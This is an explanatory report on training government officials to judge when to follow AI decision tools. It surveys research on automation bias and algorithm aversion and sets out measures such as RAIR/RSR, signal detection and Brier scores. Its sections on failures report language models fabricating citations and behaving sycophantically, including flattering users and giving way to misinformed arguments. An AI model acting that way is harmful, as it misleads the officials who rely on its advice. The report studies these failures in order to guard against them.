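# Training policymakers in the capabilities and limits of AI decision tools

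## What policymakers need to learn about AI decision tools

An AI decision tool is software that uses AI to inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. Governments are giving officials these tools, and officials use them to summarise evidence, assess situations and compare courses of action. Training is meant to teach officials when to follow a tool's advice and when to disregard it.

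*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) offers an early and fairly specific statement of what this training should achieve. The statement came out of a workshop that Chivvis and Kavanagh convened as fellows of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They gave technology and regional experts a scenario in which China had blockaded Taiwan, along with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences of each.

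The experts' first reaction was to ask why the assistant recommended what it did, and they would not trust it until they knew. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human specialists at the table, so the AI became "just another voice in the process". This questioning takes time, which is one reason Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI might slow down decisions in a crisis.

The experts also worried about the opposite reaction, deference to the AI. One participant compared an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because people might hesitate to contradict it. Under time pressure, a group could converge on the AI's answer and sideline its most experienced members. The same assistant might instead break up groupthink if its users told it to attack the favoured plan. The experts showed wariness themselves in the room, but they and the authors only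 feared that others would be deferential.

Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that a group's training and prior experience with AI could determine whether the technology helps or harms. Draft US guidance on government use of AI had begun to reflect this need for training in November 2023. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect three benefits from hands-on practice. Users would learn where a given tool works, where it falls short and why. They would also become familiar enough with it to use it when time is short. If the training covered adversaries' AI, leaders would better understand an opponent's capabilities and intentions. The workshop included two examples of such AI, a deepfake video and a machine making Beijing's decisions.

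These three claims are expert judgements from a workshop discussion of a hypothetical assistant, and the workshop did not compare trained people with untrained ones. Its participants were also specialists, who may be quicker than a minister to ask how a system works. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that the usefulness of teaching "AI literacy" depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. The three claims are therefore hypotheses, tested here against the rest of the evidence, which comes from survey experiments, trials and exercises.

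### What the tools do and how they fail

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, describes what a leader's decision-support system might do. A simple one sorts and presents data or flags a pattern, such as unusual vehicle movements around a military site. A more sophisticated one develops options and answers questions, much as the leader's staff would. The CNA team looked ahead to about 2035, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, already answer questions and draft options in ordinary prose.

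A flag is either right or wrong, but a language model may return three pages in which most statements are correct, one is false and several are matters of judgement, so the reader has to accept some of it and reject the rest.

The best-known failure of AI tools is inventing facts, which researchers call hallucination. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some still do. They also retested 50 published findings about language models, including this one, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Hallucination in niche subjects had weakened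 but not disappeared, which matters to policymakers because much of government work concerns niche subjects.

The best models now have low error rates on general factual questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a then-unreleased Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss also reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The number of cases can rise while the error rate per answer falls if many more people use the tools and some of them use weaker ones.

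The hallucination rate also depends on how the user phrases the question. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) ran 23 models on a test built from more than 60,000 terms and entities that do not exist. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases. Even the most capable models described things that do not exist, especially when the question assumed they were real. In *Can you trust AI?*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account. ChatGPT gave confident advice without pointing out that the allowance was £20,000. An official who asks for the lessons of a pilot scheme that never took place is making the same mistake, and a low hallucination rate on ordinary questions offers little protection against it.

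A second failure is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that, when asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. In experiments where participants discussed real conflicts from their own lives, a sycophantic model left them more convinced that they were right and more willing to use the model again. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also report that participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the models more. The size of the effect may well differ for policy advice, which is some distance from personal quarrels. Even so, the quality ratings suggest that asking officials how much they like a tool may be a poor way to judge it.

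Whether newer models are better in this respect depends on the kind of agreement. Queen and Zou found that models have mostly stopped abandoning a correct answer when the user challenges it, but that they have become more likely to shape their praise to the user's preferences. University of Arizona News describes research in which seven models did give way to misinformed arguments in conversation, a weakness that one-off exchanges might not reveal. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that long conversations made some models more likely to agree even when the text held no information about the user, but that models mirrored a user's political views only when the conversation revealed them. According to Penn State's account of the same research, agreement rose most when a model stored a short profile of the user in its memory. A minister's office that uses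 one account for months could easily build up a long conversation history, reveal its political views and give the model enough information for a profile.

The framing of a request can also change the recommendation, even when nobody has expressed a view. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it was already in force, but about 34% of the time when the prompt framed the same trade-off as a new proposal. Two departments that disagree could therefore each get a recommendation in their favour from the same tool. Chivvis and Kavanagh point to a related problem, that a system built by a defence ministry may recommend different actions from one built elsewhere in government because its developers build their assumptions into it.

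Missing context is harder to spot than an invented fact, because every sentence in the answer may be true of another place or an earlier date. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter identification and asylum support. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of these accurately. The two main recurring errors were giving outdated policies or figures as current and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The Open Data Institute built a separate test on UK public services and found high levels of inconsistency in current systems.

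Fast-moving events make this worse. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given misinformation about fake content and false claims then circulating online, in some cases after the charity had published its own checks. McDonnell and colleagues see a deeper version of the problem in tools meant for war or crisis. Crises are rare and each is different, so most of the data available to train such tools come from peacetime. A massive cyberattack in peacetime might look like grounds for extreme retaliation. During a major war, the same attack could be a step towards de-escalation if it were launched in place of a missile strike, and a system trained on peacetime data might miss the difference.

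Bengio and colleagues report that even leading models continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain that readers find these errors hard to catch because models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often assured language as everything else, and cannot reliably express uncertainty. The models lack calibration, which means agreement between how sure someone is and how often they are right. Ministers have learned to judge human advisers partly by their tone, but they cannot use tone to judge the accuracy of a model that lacks calibration.

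A training course cannot rely on a printed list of these failures and their rates, because many of the rates describe versions of a tool that officials no longer use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was already 15.6 months old when the study appeared online. Queen and Zou found that most of the claims they retested had disappeared or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. Courses should therefore train officials on the version they use and test the tool again whenever the supplier changes it.

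Such a course should also cover what AI tools do well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had people research political issues with either conversational AI or an internet search, and knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. A minister who refused to use conversational AI would lose a useful way to research issues.

### Relying on a tool too much, too little or appropriately

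Automation bias means following a tool's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission). A health minister would make an error of commission by banning imported vegetables because a tool attributed a food poisoning outbreak to them, even though the ministry's own laboratory had traced the outbreak to a domestic farm. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes this pattern in national security, where people over-rely on a system even when evidence contradicts it. An error of omission could occur if a housing department asked a tool to list the legal obstacles to a new rule, the tool left out a conflict with Scottish law, and no one looked for it because it was not on the list.

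Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a tool's advice when it is right. For example, a finance ministry might ignore a forecasting tool's correct warning of a shortfall this year because the tool badly missed last year's tax receipts. Ibrahim and colleagues say the causes include distrust from past errors and people's overestimation of their own abilities.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. During a flood, for example, an emergency committee might accept a tool's accurate forecast of the river level but reject its evacuation plan because the plan routes ambulances over a closed bridge. This requires discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is different from a general willingness to follow advice. A training course full of stories about AI failures will probably help officials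 catch more of a tool's mistakes, but it may do so by making them reject more advice overall, including good advice. Separating better discrimination from a general drop in reliance requires measures designed for that purpose.

All these terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the two can differ, since people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload. An official may say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable but still paste a chatbot's summary into a brief when working late.

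Kahn argues that having a "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, because the person in charge of the final decision may defer to the machine. In some tasks, the human should not intervene. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

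### Ministers, staff and operators

The Navy pilot is an operator, someone who uses a particular system directly and often for similar tasks. Air traffic controllers and radiologists are in much the same position. Operators see the machine's output, and on many tasks they find out fairly soon whether it was right. Their employers can also require them to practice. Kahn thinks militaries may be unusually well placed to manage AI because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. No one has comparable control over how cabinet members use AI.

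Ministers often receive AI output indirectly, through a brief. An adviser questions the tool, picks out what seems useful and writes the brief, which may not show the original question or which sentences the AI wrote. A minister who never saw the prompt cannot tell, for example, that it presented the policy as already in force. A consultant or think tank may also have used AI in material that the adviser relies on. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a report by the consultancy KPMG that turned out to contain AI hallucinations. A civil servant could have quoted that report in good faith without using a chatbot. For a minister, knowing a tool's limits therefore largely means knowing to ask staff what they asked the tool, what they checked and what it may have left out.

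Some misunderstandings can arise even when the leader uses the system directly. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who asks an AI whether there is evidence that an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The system answers yes because it treats "likely" as a probability above 50%, but the leader takes the word to mean something considerably higher, and so misunderstands the answer even though no fact in it is false. An operator who asked the same question every day would soon learn how the system used the word, but a head of government may ask it only once.

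People can learn where a tool fails if they make many similar decisions and are told the correct answer afterwards. A minister decides on a blockade or a bank rescue perhaps once in a career. Even years later it may be impossible to say whether the rejected option would have turned out better, and many of the choices involve values as well as facts. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is harder to detect in areas without a clear benchmark for the correct answer. Experience in office will therefore teach a minister little about the tool, so training has to supply practice cases with known answers. Operators get such feedback in their ordinary work, so results from studies of operators apply only partly to ministers. Almost no study has tested ministers or officials of similar rank directly.

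Staff use AI tools themselves, perhaps daily, on matters where they can check a date, a statute or a budget figure against the source. That makes them easier to train than ministers and, for the errors that checking can catch, probably the more important group to train. Their skills are also worth protecting. McDonnell and colleagues warn that a leader's staff may struggle to gather and analyse data themselves once they have come to rely on AI to do it. If that happened, they could no longer catch the tool's mistakes for the minister who relies on them to do so.

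## How to measure whether people use AI advice well

To test how well people use AI advice, most researchers give participants cases with known answers. The participant studies a case and gives an answer, sees the tool's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. The researchers make some recommendations wrong on purpose, and they compare the first answer with the final one to see what the advice changed.

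Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical version of this experiment with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant predicted outcomes for 50 people from short profiles, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For each case, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence in it, read an AI's prediction with a short explanation, then predicted and rated their confidence again. Each AI adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), slightly better than the 64% participants achieved before seeing any advice.

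The first answer, given before the person sees the advice, matters because a final answer that agrees with the advice doesn't show that the advice influenced it. If an official already thinks a dam is safe and the tool also rates it safe, nobody can tell whether the tool influenced the official's report that it is safe. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice. When the two differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and the person either keeps their first answer or switches to the advice, so there are four possible outcomes.

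| | Tool right, official's first answer wrong | Tool wrong, official's first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Official switches to the tool's answer | Right decision | Wrong decision (automation bias) |
| Official keeps the first answer | Wrong decision (algorithm aversion) | Right decision |

Schemmer and colleagues' measure has two ratios, one for each column:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ all disagreements in which the tool was right
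- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all disagreements in which the tool was wrong

An official who always follows the tool scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and an official who never follows it scores the reverse, so a high score on one ratio alone can simply reflect a habit of always or never following the tool. With a single AI adviser, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants averaged 0.59 on RAIR and 0.49 on RSR when they predicted incomes, but 0.36 and 0.73 when they predicted reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the difference to the higher stakes of criminal justice. On both tasks, participants ended up right in only about half of the disagreements.

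People often seem reluctant to switch to an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, some by doctors looking for skin cancer or bowel lesions and others by lay people judging headlines or hotel reviews. People who first disagreed with the AI switched in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right in about three out of five disagreements, so people lost more by ignoring good advice than they gained by resisting bad advice.

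For the many policy questions that call for a number, researchers use the weight on advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. If an official expects a scheme to cost £100 million, the tool estimates £140 million and the official settles on £110 million, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the tool, and 1 means the official adopted its figure. The weight measures only the tool's influence, so to judge whether the official was wise to move, the examiner also has to know the true cost and compare the weights on good and bad estimates.

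The three-step task has some weaknesses as a test for government. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions do not begin with an independent human answer, and that people may cling to their first answer. An adviser who starts from an AI draft might follow the tool much more readily than the task suggests, so some test cases should show the advice from the start. RAIR and RSR also measure only how people respond to advice the tool gave, so the test needs cases in which the tool fails to flag a problem in order to catch errors of omission.

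Schemmer and colleagues note that if a tool's errors have no pattern a person could spot, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the tool. A course can teach officials to tell good advice from bad only if the errors have patterns, such as outdated figures or rules from the wrong part of the country. The test should use errors that the tool really makes, or officials will learn to spot the kinds of errors the examiner tends to choose.

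Most results so far come from people unlike officials. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices, mostly crowd workers. The same measures can easily be used with officials, but officials' typical scores may differ.

### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, combines the two ratios. In Berger and colleagues' version, the hit rate is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow. The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to leave a better impression than wrong advice, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves of the same width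 with different centres. The person follows any recommendation whose impression passes a threshold.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it measures how well this person tells good advice from bad. Bias (c) is the position of the threshold, and it measures how readily they follow advice.

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

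Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A person with a negative c tends to accept advice, and one with a positive c tends to reject it.

Suppose an official disagrees with a tool in 40 cases, and the tool is right in 20 of them. Before training, the official follows 16 of the 20 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The table compares these results with those of two hypothetical courses.

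| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions | RAIR | RSR | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After Course A | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| After Course B | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Both courses halve the number of wrong recommendations that the official follows, but only Course B makes the official better at telling good advice from bad. Course A only makes the official more suspicious. After it, the official rejects six more pieces of bad advice and six more pieces of good advice, and so makes exactly as many correct decisions as before. After Course B, the official rejects just as much bad advice without rejecting any more of the good. An organiser who counted only the wrong recommendations followed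 would call both courses a success.

Course A looks harmless here only because the tool was right in half of the disagreements. Blanket suspicion does more damage when the tool is more accurate. If the tool had been right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and the official had followed right and wrong advice each at the same rate as in this example, the official would have made 28 correct decisions before training, 22 after Course A and 31 after Course B.

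No single value of c is right for every tool. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how often the tool errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong. If accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice do equal harm, an official should reject a recommendation only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. If accepting bad advice does 19 times as much harm, the official should reject on any evidence that is more likely to appear when the advice is wrong than when it is right. A course in which half the recommendations are wrong measures sensitivity efficiently, but it could leave officials far too suspicious of a tool that errs one time in 20. Organisers should at least tell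 them the tool's real error rate before they go back to work.

Small tests also give noisy scores. With 20 cases of each kind, one official's sensitivity score has a standard error of about 0.43, so even a rise from 0.59 to 1.37 could be due to chance. The measure is better suited to comparing groups than to certifying individuals.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which accuracy rose but discrimination did not. In the study, 240 adults in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices in a set of listings were reasonable. A language model had judged the same listings and was right on 75% of them. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical specifications, or both.

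Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. People followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6%, up from 56.2%). Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.31 for the plainest display and 0.38 for the richest, which barely differ, while the bias toward accepting advice grew from about −0.31 to −0.56. People made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more often with a tool that was usually right. Participants who accepted every recommendation would have been correct 75% of the time.

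Part of the effect came from a false sense of confirmation. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, participants who could see the agreement rejected 25% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% among those who could not. Yet the model was right on 75% of listings whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Officials run the same risk if they ask one chatbot to assess a policy from two sets of documents and are reassured when the answers match.

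The participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR for them. They also got no ground-truth feedback, so we don't know whether practice would have taught them to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The study does show why accuracy alone is a poor test of a course. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people follow more advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement, because they can miss a shift in the threshold.

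Berger and colleagues' data suggest a benchmark for any course. The researchers recombined existing answers to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this beat showing people the advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, although it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A department that cannot teach its staff to tell good advice from bad may do better by changing when they see the advice.

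### What questionnaires and confidence ratings can add

A questionnaire takes much less work than a set of 40 test cases, and people's answers are somewhat related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Tsuchiya and Baba compared how often people switched to the AI's answer with how intelligent they found the AI and how much pressure they felt. Only three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed weaker ones.

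Even with a perfect correlation, these questionnaires would measure only how much people rely on a tool in general, and officials who trust a tool highly may follow its good and bad advice alike. Knowledge tests have a similar gap, because an official may know that models invent sources and still miss an invented one in a brief. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested what people could do.

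Self-rated confidence can also mislead because a rise after advice may not be justified. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, confidence rose after advice in most conditions. On one task, predicting whether people on a speed date would want to meet again, average confidence among participants with a single AI adviser rose from 3.50 to 3.81 on a scale from 0 to 6, but they were right in only 46% of the cases where they and the AI had disagreed. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, since the average also covers cases where the AI agreed with them, but the rating alone cannot show how much.

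To make confidence useful, the examiner can score it against the facts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The official states the probability that each AI recommendation is right. The examiner records 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong, subtracts the stated probability, squares the result, and averages the squares over all the recommendations. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

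Suppose an official rates ten recommendations at 90% and another ten at 50%. Seven of the first ten turn out to be right, and three of the second ten. The Brier score is 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Yet the official clearly knew something, because the recommendations with the higher rating were right more often. Splitting the score into parts shows what went wrong:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

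Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. When the official said 90%, 70% of the recommendations were correct, and when the official said 50%, 30% were. The gap is 0.2 both times, so the calibration error is 0.04. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Half of all the recommendations were correct, so this gap is also 0.2 and the resolution is 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the cases and is 0.25 here. The calibration error equals the resolution, so the official's overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of recognizing which recommendations were more likely to be correct.

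A course could improve either part. An official who learned to say 70% and 30% for the same two groups would have no calibration error and a score of 0.21, but would be no better at sorting good advice from bad. If the official learned to sort so well that nine of the first ten were right and only one of the second ten, and said 90% and 10%, the score would fall to 0.09 because of better resolution, the part that reflects discrimination.

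### Measuring a course at four levels

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher on workplace training, proposed in 1959 that employers evaluate courses at four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. These levels are still the usual framework for evaluating training, and different measures suit each one.

| Level | Question | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did officials find the course useful? | Feedback forms, trust questionnaires |
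| Learning | Can they do something they could not do before? | RAIR and RSR, sensitivity and bias, Brier score, tests with seeded errors |
| Behaviour | Do they do it at work? | Audits of real briefs, records of source checks, seeded errors in routine documents |
| Results | Are decisions better? | Errors that reach ministers or the public, corrections, delays, independent reviews |

Reaction is the easiest level to measure, but it provides the least evidence about discrimination. Officials could give excellent feedback on a course that worked like Course A. At the learning level, officials should take the test before and after the course, with different cases each time. The same test can also include a strict time limit, or errors of the kind an adversary might plant.

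Behaviour at work is harder to observe. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 software developers, estimated how each would have done the job without AI, and calculated the share of steps the tool saved. Developers with one hour offloaded 45% of the steps, compared with 31% for those with four hours. Both groups reported almost the same mental effort, so a survey on effort would have missed the difference. A minister's office is unlikely to accept that much recording, but it could more easily let an auditor take ten recent briefs and ask the staff who wrote them to show where each AI-supplied figure came from. A department could also plant errors in routine documents, much as employers send fake phishing emails, provided someone removes any errors the staff miss before they influence a real decision.

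The results of decisions matter most, but they are the hardest measure to attribute to a training course because many other things affect them. Errors that reach the minister's desk are probably the best available substitute, because they are more frequent than major decisions and an auditor can count them.

### When a policy question has no agreed answer

RAIR, sensitivity and the Brier score all require a known right answer, which nobody can supply for a decision such as whether to ban a pesticide. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have developed these measures mostly for tasks with fixed answers, and that measures for generative AI, whose output often has no fixed answer to compare with, remain largely unexplored. Three substitutes seem workable, and each assesses a different part of how people use AI advice.

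The first is an expert rubric. Experts who disagree about the ban can still agree that a good brief dates its evidence, identifies who would lose from each option and separates facts from value judgements. Peh and colleagues split each requirement into yes-or-no questions and count it as met only if every answer is yes. They also require the brief's author to refer any decision that belongs to someone else to that person, since language models readily recommend a course of action even when the user has no authority to choose it. Markers should not know who has taken the course.

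A rubric can easily measure the AI tool's ability instead of the person's. Peh and colleagues marked 155 simulated attempts in which the candidate simply submitted the AI's answer. Only one reached the passing standard, but 85 met the basic requirements. Before giving a rubric to officials, organisers should use it to mark several briefs that the tool wrote alone. If those briefs pass, the rubric is too easy. Peh and colleagues also switch the AI off after people submit their work and ask them questions about it, which would expose an adviser who cannot explain their own brief. Their institute is developing a commercial-style skills test on these principles, but the supporting evidence so far comes from simulated candidates.

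Examiners can also check whether officials verify sources. They might choose the five claims a brief most depends on, record whether the official opened the source for each, and ask the official whether it supports the claim, since people can open a document without reading it. At least one citation should be to a real document that does not support the claim, because an official who only does a quick search to confirm that the document exists would miss the problem.

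Planting factual errors in a brief gives part of it right answers, even though the policy question has none. Suppose a brief contains six false statements and six true but surprising ones. One adviser flags all six false statements and five of the true ones. Another flags four false statements and no true ones. Counting only the errors caught would put the first adviser ahead. But if wrongly flagged truths count as false alarms and caught errors as hits, the second adviser is better at telling true from false, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.83 against 0.67. These figures use the usual correction of adding half to each count and one to each total, because a rate of 0 or 1 would make d′ infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend including surprising truths because advisers could otherwise score well just by being suspicious.

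Planting errors takes care. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes revealed the plan, so they now use code to insert errors into its draft. They also found that the model corrected every planted error when it had both the draft and the source. Having a model check a draft against its source may be good practice in an office, but a test of the official's own judgement has to take place with the tool switched off.

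Ministers need a different version of the test, because they usually read what others have drafted. The examiner could give the minister a short brief that deliberately leaves out something important, such as a legal obstacle. An adviser in the room would know about the omission but mention it only if asked what the tool might have left out. The examiner could then score the minister on whether they asked.

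## Survey experiments on soldiers and the public

In a survey experiment, researchers give people randomly chosen versions of the same task or scenario and compare their answers. Researchers can run one online with thousands of people, and soldiers can finish it in a few minutes, so much of the evidence on how military personnel respond to AI advice comes from such surveys.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used this method to find out who is most prone to automation bias. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail.

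Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and accurate feedback. They then played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. The last five were harder, and the picture could hide one of the three features completely. After their first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a "team member" and could then change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that the team member had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized the adviser, the description and whether the recommendation was right.

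They also scored each person's background in AI, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of changing the first answer was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, people who know a little over-rely on it, and the effect levels off as knowledge grows. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

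If they are right, a short introductory course, such as a morning of demonstrations, could lead a minister who had avoided AI to rely on it too much, and the minister might never take the longer course that would correct this.

The evidence for that risk is fairly weak, however. The curve shows how often people changed their answers, and about half of the recommendations were right, so many of the changes were improvements. The people with the most background also changed their answers less often than those with the least, so if rarely switching is a sign of aversion, the most knowledgeable people were the most averse.

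A result in the study's appendix comes closer to measuring whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Horowitz and Kahn calculated the share of answer changes that were improvements among people who got fewer than three practice rounds right. The share was around 50% for those with little background in AI, roughly what switching at random would produce, and nearly 70% for those with the most. People who know more about AI may therefore be better at choosing when to follow it, at least when they are weak at the task itself.

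Nobody in the experiment took a course, though. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background, and probably in other ways too. High scores were also rare, with three-quarters of participants below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 and only 25 people answering both quiz questions correctly. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so an official who uses a chatbot every day might now get a score that was rare in the experiment, without having learned anything about when chatbots fail. The background score measures exposure to AI, whereas a good course would give officials practice in catching a particular tool's mistakes. The result gives organisers a reason to test officials after an introductory session rather than assume that any exposure helps.

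### The West Point comparison

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that says states should train personnel in the capabilities and limits of these systems, partly to reduce automation bias. Many readers have taken *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) as evidence that such training works. In May 2025 the researchers gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

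The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI, and its theme for that academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues nevertheless thought that officers who expect to fight at high speed might rely on AI too heavily, or that their training might make them more careful.

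To measure errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
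| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The rates in the second row look low because they include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. The third row excludes those rounds, and the gap remains.

The two groups seem equally averse to good advice, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them readier to accept correct advice. The figures in the last row are weak evidence for this, because the rejections almost certainly include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. About half of the advice was right, so the cadets received right advice in roughly 258 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as rejections. If all 229 were real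 rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong almost 90% of the time, even though these were the easier rounds of a task on which they had scored 77% in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

Aversion to AI can be as harmful as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988. They say the crew had overridden a correct computer identification. To test whether cadets show the same aversion, researchers would need to count only the rounds in which the cadet and the AI disagreed, as the RAIR and RSR measures do.

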